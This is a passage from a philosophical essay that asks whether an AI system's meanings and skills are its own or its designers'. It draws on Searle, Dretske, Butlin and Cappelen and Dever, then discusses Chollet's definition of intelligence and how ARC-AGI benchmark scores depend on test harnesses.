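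So Premise 2 is doubtful if "designed" has to mean that somebody had a purpose in mind. But rejecting it has an awkward consequence. Suppose that on an abandoned planet, machines that copy themselves with occasional errors eventually produce a robot identical to the sleeper's, including its capsule, without anybody intending it to do anything. If only an intelligent designer can make a thing's purposes derived, this robot's purposes are original and those of the sleeper's robot are derived, although the two would do and "think" the same things in every situation. That distinction might be sensible as a description of their histories, but it seems an odd way to decide which of them really wants to reach the river.

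The argument about Napoleon also supports the case for the robot. The sleeper never had in mind the reservoir or the other robots that his robot would meet there. If a thought can't get its subject from a source that never had that subject in mind, then the robot's thoughts about the reservoir and those other robots didn't get their subjects from him.

### Caused by a designer or interpreted by one

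The other way to answer the argument is to reject Premise 1, because a designer can give a thing purposes that do not remain the designer's. Suppose that a couple have a child so that somebody will run the farm, and bring her up to do so, but she becomes a violinist. Her parents are a large part of the reason that she exists and can want anything, but the wish to play the violin is her own.

A sentence depends on people in a different way, because their use of it gives it its meaning. If they all began to use "Elba" for another island, a sentence containing the name would be about that island. The coin detector depends on people in the same way, so a new owner could turn its successes into mistakes.

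The robot is more like the daughter. Suppose that in 2250 a farmer finds it, takes it for a mechanical bull and charges visitors to watch it. His interpretation doesn't change what the robot is doing. It still goes round his fences to reach the water, and anyone who wants to predict where it will be tomorrow should think about fuel and danger rather than how bulls behave. The farmer's interpretation doesn't fit what the robot does, whereas both owners' interpretations of the coin detector fit everything it does.

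This seems to me a good reason to reject Premise 1. Human purposes can then be original even though natural selection produced them, and we can no longer argue that the robot's purposes must be derived because somebody built it. There may still be some other reason why the robot can't have purposes of its own. Dretske, for instance, thinks that an artefact would need to learn before its states could have meanings of their own.

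### The powers of the brain

Searle has such a reason. He would also reject Premise 1, because he doesn't think it matters who or what designed a thing. He thinks machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. In his view, the robot lacks purposes because it only runs a program, and no program is enough to produce intentionality.

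Searle also imagines himself inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera and some of those he hands out drive the robot's motors. He still doesn't know what any of them mean. This argument has the same weakness as his reply about memorising the rules, because it assumes that if the man inside doesn't understand, nothing does.

Dennett complains in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* that Searle never specifies these powers. Searle can fairly answer that we don't need to know how the brain produces understanding to see that shuffling symbols doesn't produce it. But without knowing which powers matter, nobody can check whether the robot has them. The robot has sensors, motors and a fuel supply to protect, none of which is a program.

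Searle also points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add. His argument depends on whether understanding is more like getting wet or like adding, and the Chinese room mainly persuades people who already think it is like getting wet.

### Meaning from history and surroundings

One can also ask what a machine's outputs mean without first deciding whether it has a mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) does this for an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a bank customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question.

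Cappelen and Dever argue that the meaning of SmartCredit's output depends largely on its history and surroundings, so they think she is looking for it in the wrong place. They compare this to a banknote, whose value depends on how people use it and can't be explained by examining its threads under a microscope. Their view is a form of externalism, which holds that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words and thoughts are about.

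Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from person to person. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market can then use it to talk about Feynman, even if he knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist. SmartCredit's engineers trained it on old cases that people had labeled high or low risk, and adjusted it until its outputs matched those labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training, in place of a naming ceremony, ties its output to the property of being high risk.

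It can be hard to say exactly what a system has been trained to do. If a programmer wrongly marks three reliable borrowers as high risk, it is unclear whether she has trained the network to detect high risk or to detect "high risk or one of these three people". Or suppose a program trained to detect cancer keeps adjusting its categories until it often disagrees with its training examples. It might have become better than doctors at detecting cancer, found a more useful medical category, or simply gone wrong. To say which, one has to decide whether its output is still about cancer.

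Cappelen and Dever would choose between such interpretations partly by asking which gives the system's users the most knowledge. In one of their examples, SmartCredit is bad at judging bitcoin speculators, and its output might mean either "high risk" or "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". The better interpretation can depend on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators anyway. So a change in the bank's policy could change what the output means even if SmartCredit's weights stayed the same, much as the move to Panama changed what the coin detector detected.

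This again looks like derived intentionality rather than meaning of SmartCredit's own, and Cappelen and Dever don't claim otherwise. They set aside whether such systems have minds, and admit that they haven't refuted a sceptic who thinks all talk of what an AI system "says" is loose. But their use of Kripke weakens the argument that a machine can't really refer to things because it depends on other people for what its words refer to. The man in the market also depends on other people for what "Feynman" refers to, and we still take him to be talking about Feynman.

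### The words of a language model

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, learns to continue text that people have written. If it produces the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", the sentence is clearly about Napoleon, as it would be if a photocopier had produced it. It is less clear whether the model itself refers to Napoleon in the way the man in the market refers to Feynman.

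The model is connected to Napoleon because people who were talking about him wrote the texts it was trained on, and training adjusted its weights to fit how they used his name. A photocopier has a connection too, but it can only reproduce the sentence in front of it, whereas the model can use his name in a new sentence and answer a question about him that nobody has asked before. In that respect, the model is more like the man in the market.

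But Kripke also requires that someone who picks up a name intв­end to use it for the same person as those he got it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has broken the chain. Cappelen and Dever replace this intention, which SmartCredit lacks, with training on marked examples. Text prediction doesn't supply quite the same thing, since nobody has to mark which sentences are about the emperor and which are about the aardvark. One could argue that the model's sensitivity to context can take the place of the intention. A follower of Searle will say that the model has only learned which squiggles go with which, and that the man in the market differs from it because he knows what a physicist is.

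Even if Searle is right about this, the model's words get their meaning from everyone who speaks English, not from its programmers or engineers, whose own words depend on the same shared meaning. If the model writes that Napoleon died on Elba, the sentence is false, because he died on St Helena. A company can't make it true by being satisfied with it, whereas the Pepsi-Cola franchise's satisfaction could make a coin detector right to accept quarter-balboas.

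## Why learning might make a competence the system's own

Fred Dretske argued that a machine's symbols make no difference to it if they mean something only by human agreement, but he did not think machines had to stay that way. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he describes how a state inside an animal can come to mean something to the animal itself, but only if the animal learns. If he is right, a machine that learns might also have a competence of its own, even though engineers built it.

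### When meaning explains behaviour

Dretske says that an intelligent thing must do more than think and act: "The thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing". Grzankowski (2024) quotes this criterion in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* and retells the example that goes with it. A soprano sings a word that means "love" on a high note, and a glass shatters. The glass would also have shattered if the same sound had meant something else, and it would have survived if she had sung the word at a lower pitch, so the word's meaning doesn't explain why the glass shattered.

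Grzankowski compares two kicks. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg jerks. When the patient kicks the doctor in revenge for an injection, the leg may move in much the same way, but this time it moves because of what the patient thinks.

It isn't obvious how a thought's meaning could explain a movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the problem with a man called Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. His muscles contract because electrical impulses reach them, and a biologist could presumably trace those impulses back without mentioning a drink. Dretske's solution is that Fred's desire and belief explain something different from what the biologist explains.

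### Two causes of one movement

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, calls an event that regularly brings about an effect the triggering cause of that effect. A structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger have that effect. In his example, moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor on the screen, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

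Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend whose garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that starts the motor. That explains what triggered the door, but the visitors will still want to know why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

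An ordinary thermostat's behavior has the same two kinds of cause. In an example from *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993), the temperature in a house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and this triggers the heater. But the drop doesn't explain why the thermostat's strip controls the heater and not the washing machine. An engineer connected the strip to the heater because he knew that the strip bends as the temperature changes.

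Dretske says the strip's bending "indicates" the temperature, which means only that the two reliably go together. Indication in this sense is common. As Lockery and Stich point out, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that a lot of rain fell that year. For Dretske, an indicator represents something only when its function is to indicate that thing in particular. The strip has the function of indicating temperature because the engineer gave it that function.

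So what the strip indicates helps explain why the heater comes on, but only through the engineer's knowledge of it. His belief about the strip explains the wiring whether or not that belief is true. If he had wrongly believed that the strip bent in response to damp and had connected it to a dehumidifier, the strip would control the dehumidifier because he thought it indicated damp, even though it doesn't.

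Dretske can't use a case like this to explain what thought is, because the engineer's thoughts are part of the explanation. In an essay quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he says that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. He needs a case in which an indicator gains control of a movement because of what it indicates, without anyone knowing what that is.

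### The rat and the light

He finds one in a rat that learns a signal. The rat is in a cage with a lever and a light, and pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. From the start, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but this state doesn't make the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food. After this has happened often enough, the state begins to make the rat press the lever.

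The light triggers each of the rat's presses. The structuring cause is the rat's training, in which an internal state gained control of the paw because it indicated the light. If the state had indicated a noise in the corridor instead, pressing in that state would have produced food no more often than pressing at any other time. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating the light and is a simple kind of belief. The experimenter arranged the light and the food, but she didn't need to know that the state existed.

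Lockery and Stich ask whether real nervous systems work like this. They know of little evidence about how animals learn from the results of their own actions, so they look at simpler learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches the slug's siphon, a fleshy spout, sensory neurons there excite motor neurons that pull in the gill. Experimenters activated one sensory neuron while shocking the slug's tail. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another sensory neuron whose activity they had not paired with a shock. The learning strengthened an existing connection instead of making a new one. Lockery and Stich say this doesn't matter to Dretske, provided the connection grew stronger because of what the neuron indicated.

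Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates the criterion as three conditions, which apply to machines as easily as to rats:

1. A state inside the system goes reliably with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

### Machines that learn from reward

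An ordinary program doesn't meet these conditions. Grzankowski describes a computer in which eight binary digits are an instruction to load something from memory. The digits have this meaning because a designer arranged for them to trigger that operation, just as the engineer arranged for the strip to turn on the heater. Most of Deep Blue's evaluation function is similar, since IBM's staff set its values by hand.

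DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do, is more like the rat. Butlin explains that it received the screen image as input and the game's score as its reward. Suppose it is learning a game with a bat and a ball, and some pattern of activity in the network tends to occur when the ball is falling to the left. If moving the bat left then leads to points, the pattern will come to cause that move. The engineers don't have to know that the pattern exists, let alone what it indicates.

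But they did choose to reward the network for scoring points, and if they had reversed the sign of the score, it would have learned to play badly. Someone might conclude that their knowledge explains the network's connections after all, just as the engineer's knowledge explains the thermostat's.

This doesn't follow, since the engineers can claim at most the aim of scoring points, not the skill of scoring them. Their choice explains why training favours connections that lead to points, but why this particular pattern leads to points when it moves the bat left depends on what the pattern indicates and how the game works. Nor does Dretske require an animal to have learned its basic wants. According to Ludwig, he takes a "pure desire" for something to be a tendency to form connections that produce it, and the rat didn't have to learn to want food. If getting a want from natural selection doesn't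 disqualify the rat, getting one from an engineer needn't disqualify DQN.

Butlin thinks the three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned from pictures that people had labelled. A pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda", partly because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything, and Butlin doesn't want to call it an agent.

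He adds that an agent must learn to choose outputs for what they lead to. DQN does this. Suppose that one move scores 5 points immediately and leads nowhere, while another scores nothing but makes it possible to score 10 on the next turn. DQN estimates the value of a move as

immediate reward + (discount × value of the best next move)

With a discount of 0.9, the first move is worth 5 and the second is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so DQN learns to choose the second. AlexNet can't learn to give up a smaller immediate reward for a larger later one, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

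Butlin's objection is a good one if the criterion is meant to identify agents. But a system can have a competence without being an agent, and AlexNet's skill at sorting pictures may be its own even if it has no aims. The people who labelled the training pictures might have a claim to the skill, since they recognised what the pictures showed and supplied the right answers. But they knew nothing about the patterns inside AlexNet, whereas the thermostat's engineer knew exactly what the strip indicated.

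Ludwig has a different complaint, that Dretske ties a belief too closely to one movement. A man who believes that a colleague has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult or begin to plot revenge, depending on what else he believes and wants. The effect of a state that learning has connected to pressing a lever doesn't seem to vary much in this way.

Some machines can use what they learn to choose among several responses, though far less flexibly than a person can. Butlin describes a method called R-Max, in which a system learns two tables, one of what each action leads to and one of how much reward each situation brings. It then looks several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. If the rewards change, the system can use what it has learned about the consequences of its actions to choose different actions.

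### Intelligence that engineers can't install

*Can intelligence be artificial?* (Dretske 1993) argues that it cannot. As Butlin reports the argument, genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier.

Dretske wrote to Daniel Dennett about a robot that guards a sleeper for four centuries. He thought it logically possible for people to build an artefact that later acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when built. He expected that some of the robot's states would probably acquire meanings of their own during its first days or years of service, as it responded to its surroundings.

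The two statements are compatible if "artificial" describes the intelligence and not the machine. Engineers can build a machine that becomes intelligent, but they can't install the intelligence. On this view, whatever the programmer put in isn't the machine's intelligence, so the argument that the programmer put the intelligence in is mistaken.

### States destined to gain a meaning

Paul McNamara, replying to Dretske in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), doubts that a state must come from learning for its meaning to govern behaviour. A machine can acquire a new state that represents something, but a state it already has can also begin to represent something. McNamara suggests that engineers could load a machine with states "destined" to gain particular meanings, and those meanings would then affect what the machine did.

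Suppose a factory builds an apple-picking machine with an internal state that responds to red things and already moves the arm. The machine also has a mechanism that weakens any connection that doesn't bring in ripe fruit. Most of the red things in the orchard are ripe apples, so the connection between the state and the arm survives. After a month, the state still moves the arm partly because it indicates ripe apples. Dretske could then say that the state represents ripe apples, even though the engineers planned the whole process.

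This leaves Dretske's view of where a competence comes from largely intact. The engineers foresaw the orchard's effect on the connection, but the connection still depended on that effect and would have faded in a field of red poppies. The example is more damaging if his criterion is meant to identify what has the competence. The machine picked apples just as well on its first day as on its thirtieth, so if the competence became its own during the month, this made no difference to what it could do.

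Ludwig finds a related problem with timing in Dretske's own examples. The rat's state gets its meaning when it comes to control the paw because it indicates the light. By then it already controls the paw, so the meaning comes too late to explain how it gained control. It gained control because it indicated the light during training. A defender of Dretske can say that mentioning the meaning points to this earlier fact. Ludwig replies that it is then mysterious why we don't mention the earlier fact directly. On either view, the explanation is about how the rat acquired its skill of pressing the lever when the light was on.

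### When does learning end?

Monarch butterflies taste foul to birds because of a substance they get from milkweed. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack it. Lockery and Stich ask what a bird's internal state represents when the bird has learned to avoid monarchs and therefore avoids viceroys too. If the state represents monarchs, the bird makes a mistake whenever it avoids a viceroy, but if it represents "monarchs or viceroys", the bird is right every time.

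Some critics take Dretske to be committed to saying that the bird's state represents only foul-tasting monarchs, because those were the butterflies the bird learned from. They object that this gives the wrong result for a rat that gets food after only some flashes of a light. The rat's state would represent only the flashes that were followed by food, although the rat can't tell them from the others and presses the lever for all of them.

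Jerry Fodor's objection concerns when such mistakes become possible. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning while the animal is learning, and it can misrepresent something only after that. If the bird finishes learning on Monday night, a viceroy it meets on Monday might help determine what the state means, while the state would misrepresent one it meets on Tuesday. Fodor asks what marks the end of the learning period.

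For some machines, learning does stop at a definite point. Brooks froze MENACE's beads after 4,000 games, and Butlin notes that engineers sometimes stop training a system once it is good enough. But Brooks could have stopped after 3,999 games, and it would be odd if the last game had given the beads their meaning. Butlin thinks systems trained by reward become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. He also thinks they remain agents after training stops, because learning still explains their outputs.

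If the change is gradual, there is no need for a precise moment at which learning ends, but that doesn't settle what the bird's state represents. So Fodor's question weakens Dretske's claim that learning gives a state one definite meaning. It does little to weaken the claim that the bird's skill came from learning, or that the bird has the skill, because the bird avoids foul-tasting butterflies however one describes its internal state.

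### The cuckoo that never learned

A cuckoo hatches in the nest of another species. It immediately looks for other eggs and tries to roll any it finds over the edge. This gets rid of its rivals for the foster parents' attention. The chick has had no chance to learn this behavior and surely has no idea why it is doing it.

Dretske says that beliefs and desires explain only behaviour that a creature has acquired during its life, and that there are no innate beliefs. Dennett uses the cuckoo against him, and Dretske accepts that beliefs and desires do not explain its innate behaviour. Butlin points out that plants and thermostats would count as agents if learning were not required, so Dretske has a reason to keep the requirement. The scarlet gilia, for example, is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must respond to the season and bring about the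 change.

Dennett replies that natural selection also works by trial and error. If a rat's successes and failures can connect a state to a movement because of what the state indicates, the successes and failures of a cuckoo's ancestors can do the same. This seems right, but the criterion still works as an account of where a competence came from if it includes selection as well as learning. Neither process requires anyone to know what the state indicates, whereas an engineer wiring a thermostat does need to know.

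A cuckoo chick can clear a nest without having learned how, and nobody else could plausibly own that ability. A competence can therefore be a system's own without being learned, so the criterion fails as an account of what has a competence. Dretske may still be right that the chick isn't intelligent, since it would presumably treat a plaster egg in the same way.

Learning seems more important in a machine because its designer may have thought of the clever part. If the machine learned that part without anyone having worked it out, the designer can't claim to have thought of it. The cuckoo never had a designer, so learning isn't needed to rule one out.

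### A copy with no past

Suppose someone trains a MENACE for 4,000 games and then copies its beads, colour for colour, into a second set of matchboxes. The second set plays as well as the original from the start, but it hasn't learned anything. On a strict reading of Dretske's criterion, only the original set's skill is its own.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a human being that is produced by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Dretske's theory among those that conflict with the intuition that Swampman has thoughts, because these theories make the content of a thought depend on its history. Ludwig gives a less strange example, in which you become convinced that somebody has existed for only five minutes. You would still explain what he did by his reasons, and this is especially clear if the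 person is you.

Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. He takes the same view of a system that learns to imitate a reward-trained one by being shown the right output for each input. The imitator might behave exactly like the original, but Butlin says it isn't an agent because its outputs have a different history. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but it would be strange to say that only the original could play a game that both systems play equally well.

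The copied matchboxes have more of a history than Swampman does. Their beads are arranged as they are because of the games the first set played, and whoever copied them didn't need to know what any of the beads did. Any explanation of why the second set tends to open in a corner would have to mention those games. By Dretske's criterion, the copy's skill can therefore still be traced to learning, even though the learning happened in the first set.

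Suppose there are two more sets with exactly the same beads. In one, the beads fell into the boxes by a very unlikely coincidence. In the other, an expert worked out how likely each move should be and counted the beads in by hand. The four sets got their skill from learning, copying, luck and an expert's thought, but with the same operator they all play equally well. Someone who bought one second-hand could find out how good it was by playing against it, but would have to ask the seller where its skill came from.

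## Having a skill and being able to acquire one

A few games against a MENACE can show how well it plays noughts and crosses, but not how quickly it could learn a different game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that AI researchers should use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn. He thinks a machine's skill at one task is poor evidence of this ability, because its developers can give it as much skill as they want.

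### Two ways to buy a skill

One way to give a machine a skill is to build in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the program will solve the puzzle too, but Chollet says that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He compares the program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof. He gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. He thinks T. G. Evans, who wrote it, had solved the puzzles himself in a general form and put his solution into code.

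The other way is to add data. A program could store an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handle a new situation by finding the most similar one and repeating its response. With enough records it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at coping with situations unlike those it had stored. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much this way. OpenAI Five, for example, practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

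Skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a grandmaster must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess that well can presumably learn many other things. Chollet says the same inference doesn't hold for a chess program, because it didn't get its skill the way a person does.

His remark about the engineer concerns where the program's answers came from, not what has the skill now. He treats skill as a property of the program and intelligence as a property of whatever produced the program. When developers use data to give a program skill, its answers may not reflect anyone's intelligence, as with the moves in a chess endgame table.

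### Situations that nobody prepared for

Researchers usually test a trained system on examples that were not in its training data. Chollet thinks this test is too easy, because the developer may have seen similar examples and built into the system whatever those examples require. He proposes a stricter standard, "developer-aware generalization", which requires a system to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. This in effect treats the developer as part of the system.

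If this standard is taken literally, Deep Blue met it in every game, because it found good moves in positions that nobody at IBM had seen. But Chollet also says that a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possibility doesn't generalise at all, because the game has no uncertainty. He would presumably say something similar about Deep Blue, because its designers knew the rules that produce every position and built the machine for those rules.

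So it matters how new a situation is. Chollet uses "local generalisation" for a system's ability to handle new examples of a familiar task, such as photographs of cats it hasn't seen. Broad generalisation covers situations the developers could not foresee within a family of related tasks. A household robot would show it by walking into a stranger's kitchen and making coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet thought only living things could do this.

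### The definition as a formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. To make this precise, he uses the lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and suppose that it is 1,000 bits long. The terms of his formula are then as follows:

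- **Priors (P)** are the share of the program that the system supplies before it starts to learn. If someone who had the untrained system would need only 400 more bits to specify the program, P is 0.6.
- **Experience (E)** is the share supplied by practice. It includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, so a fast learner isn't penalised for sitting through repetitions.
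- **Generalisation difficulty (G)** is the share that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the simplest program that did perfectly in practice.
- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which one compares systems.

Chollet illustrates the third term, generalisation difficulty, with points on a line. A learner sees the point −0.75 labelled "false" and the point 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples predicts later cases poorly.

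The formula is

intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value the person making the comparison places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p is the probability of each course. A system that learns the task only half the time therefore gets less credit.

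Suppose that systems A and B both learn a game, always succeed and end up equally good at it. A's engineers knew the game well and built in 600 of the 1,000 bits, while B's built in 100. Each system gets another 200 bits from practice, and we can suppose that the simplest program that fits the practice supplies the same 200. (Neither system has to end up with the shortest program itself, only with one that plays well enough.)

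| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| G / (P + E) | 0.25 | 2.33 |

B scores about nine times as high as A for the same skill. The knowledge that A's engineers built in lowers A's score both by increasing the denominator and by reducing the numerator, since it leaves less for A to learn. If they had built in the whole program, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, so A would score zero however well it played.

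Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet hopes for useful approximations and doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

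### The ARC tests

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that developers would find hard to prepare for. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line has to bounce off a red obstacle. The tasks require no language or schooling, only what Chollet takes to be basic human knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret. He also avoided generating most of the tasks by computer, because a developer who worked out how the generator operated could solve all of its tasks at once.

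Chollet warned that the test might have shortcuts he hadn't thought of. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the secret tasks by searching through possible programs by brute force. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), later systems beat the first version of the test with large amounts of computing power. The second version was meant to resist this, and the best entry in the 2025 competition reached only 24 per cent.

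*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and says this supports Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. But it compares cost and performance, and Chollet's formula doesn't include cost. A system's cost doesn't show how much experience it needed or how much of its performance comes from what its developers built in.

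The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. The ratio is squared, so a machine that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. People solved all the games, but no leading model scored even 1 per cent overall.

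The official ranking excluded any harness made for the test. A harness is the software around a trained model that feeds it inputs, manages its memory and carries out its outputs. The organisers wanted to measure the model, not the human intelligence built into a system for the task. One of their results supports this policy. With a handmade harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Most of the first score seems to have come from the makers' knowledge of that game.

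Developers can prepare for a type of game even when the games themselves are secret. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, attributed the gain to better reasoning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when one game combined its rules in a less familiar way. This fits the idea that training had prepared Opus 5 for a type of game, but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

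Scores have since risen close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, and more than 97 per cent for several models from Google and Anthropic. On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the first version of the test and 81.7 per cent on the second, but only 2.55 per cent on the third. The third version also requires exploration, so it is harder in more than one way. Still, a model with a general ability to acquire new skills should not do so well on one test of that ability and so badly on another. This supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such a test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

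### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated the ability of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning the model had produced before choosing it. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

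Chollet's reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as people report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives the model's scores on private games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

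| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the second harness with reasoning set to "none" than on the first at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness alone. But a harness can't play a game without a model, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with much the same kind of memory. It played a different set of games, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model matters too.

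Asking whether the score came from Astra or the harness may be a mistake. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe a battery, a wire and a socket that together will light any bulb screwed into the socket. No single part or pair of parts can do this, so they say the ability belongs to the whole. They think intelligence, too, always belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. If so, the ability to score 99.9 per cent belongs to Astra and the harness together.

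This seems right about who or what has the ability, but it leaves open whether the harness's engineers supplied the clever part. The handmade harness for Opus 4.6 included strategies for a particular game, which were useless in another. The Provider Adapter harness, as ARC Prize describes it, keeps and condenses what the model has already produced. If Astra learns on its fifth turn that a certain button rotates a wheel, and uses this on its fiftieth, the engineers enabled Astra to keep a discovery it made itself.

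We count a person's memory as part of the person. If a chess player lost all her thoughts after every move and had only her notes to go on, she would play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that her usual skill belonged to her memory rather than to her. This is a good reason to count the memory in the harness as part of the system whose intelligence is in question, even though engineers built it separately.

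ARC Prize still reports both scores. It thinks a future machine with general intelligence should manage on the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. It is fair to test this, because a person who knew she would forget whatever she didn't write down could learn to take better notes. But a low score may mean that a model takes poor notes, not that it can't work out the game.

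### Skill without further learning

Suppose a carpenter suffers a brain injury and can no longer form lasting memories. She can still make a good staircase, and nobody would say the skill was no longer hers. Chollet can agree, since he distinguishes skill from intelligence. But she may also arrive at a house with crooked walls and work out how to fit a staircase there. That looks like intelligence, even though she will have forgotten the solution by the next day.

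A trained model is in a similar position if its weights no longer change. Chollet's own example is a neural network that learns to play a game. He calls the training procedure the "intelligent system" and the finished network a "skill program", a product with no intelligence of its own. On this view, the intelligence behind MENACE would lie in the rule for adding and removing beads. Yet that rule is short enough to fit on a postcard and can't play noughts and crosses. It is strange to call the rule intelligent but deny that anything it produces is.

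The distinction works better for a network that plays only one game than for Astra. When Astra starts a new game on ARC-AGI-3, it doesn't know the rules, and its weights stay the same throughout. It still finds out what the controls do, writes this down in its own shorthand and uses it to plan. One of its notes records the turn, the player's position, what he is carrying and which way he faces. So the finished model, together with its notes and retained reasoning, can acquire a skill during a session. Chollet's formalism allows this, because it lets a learner store what it learns in any internal state, not just in weights.

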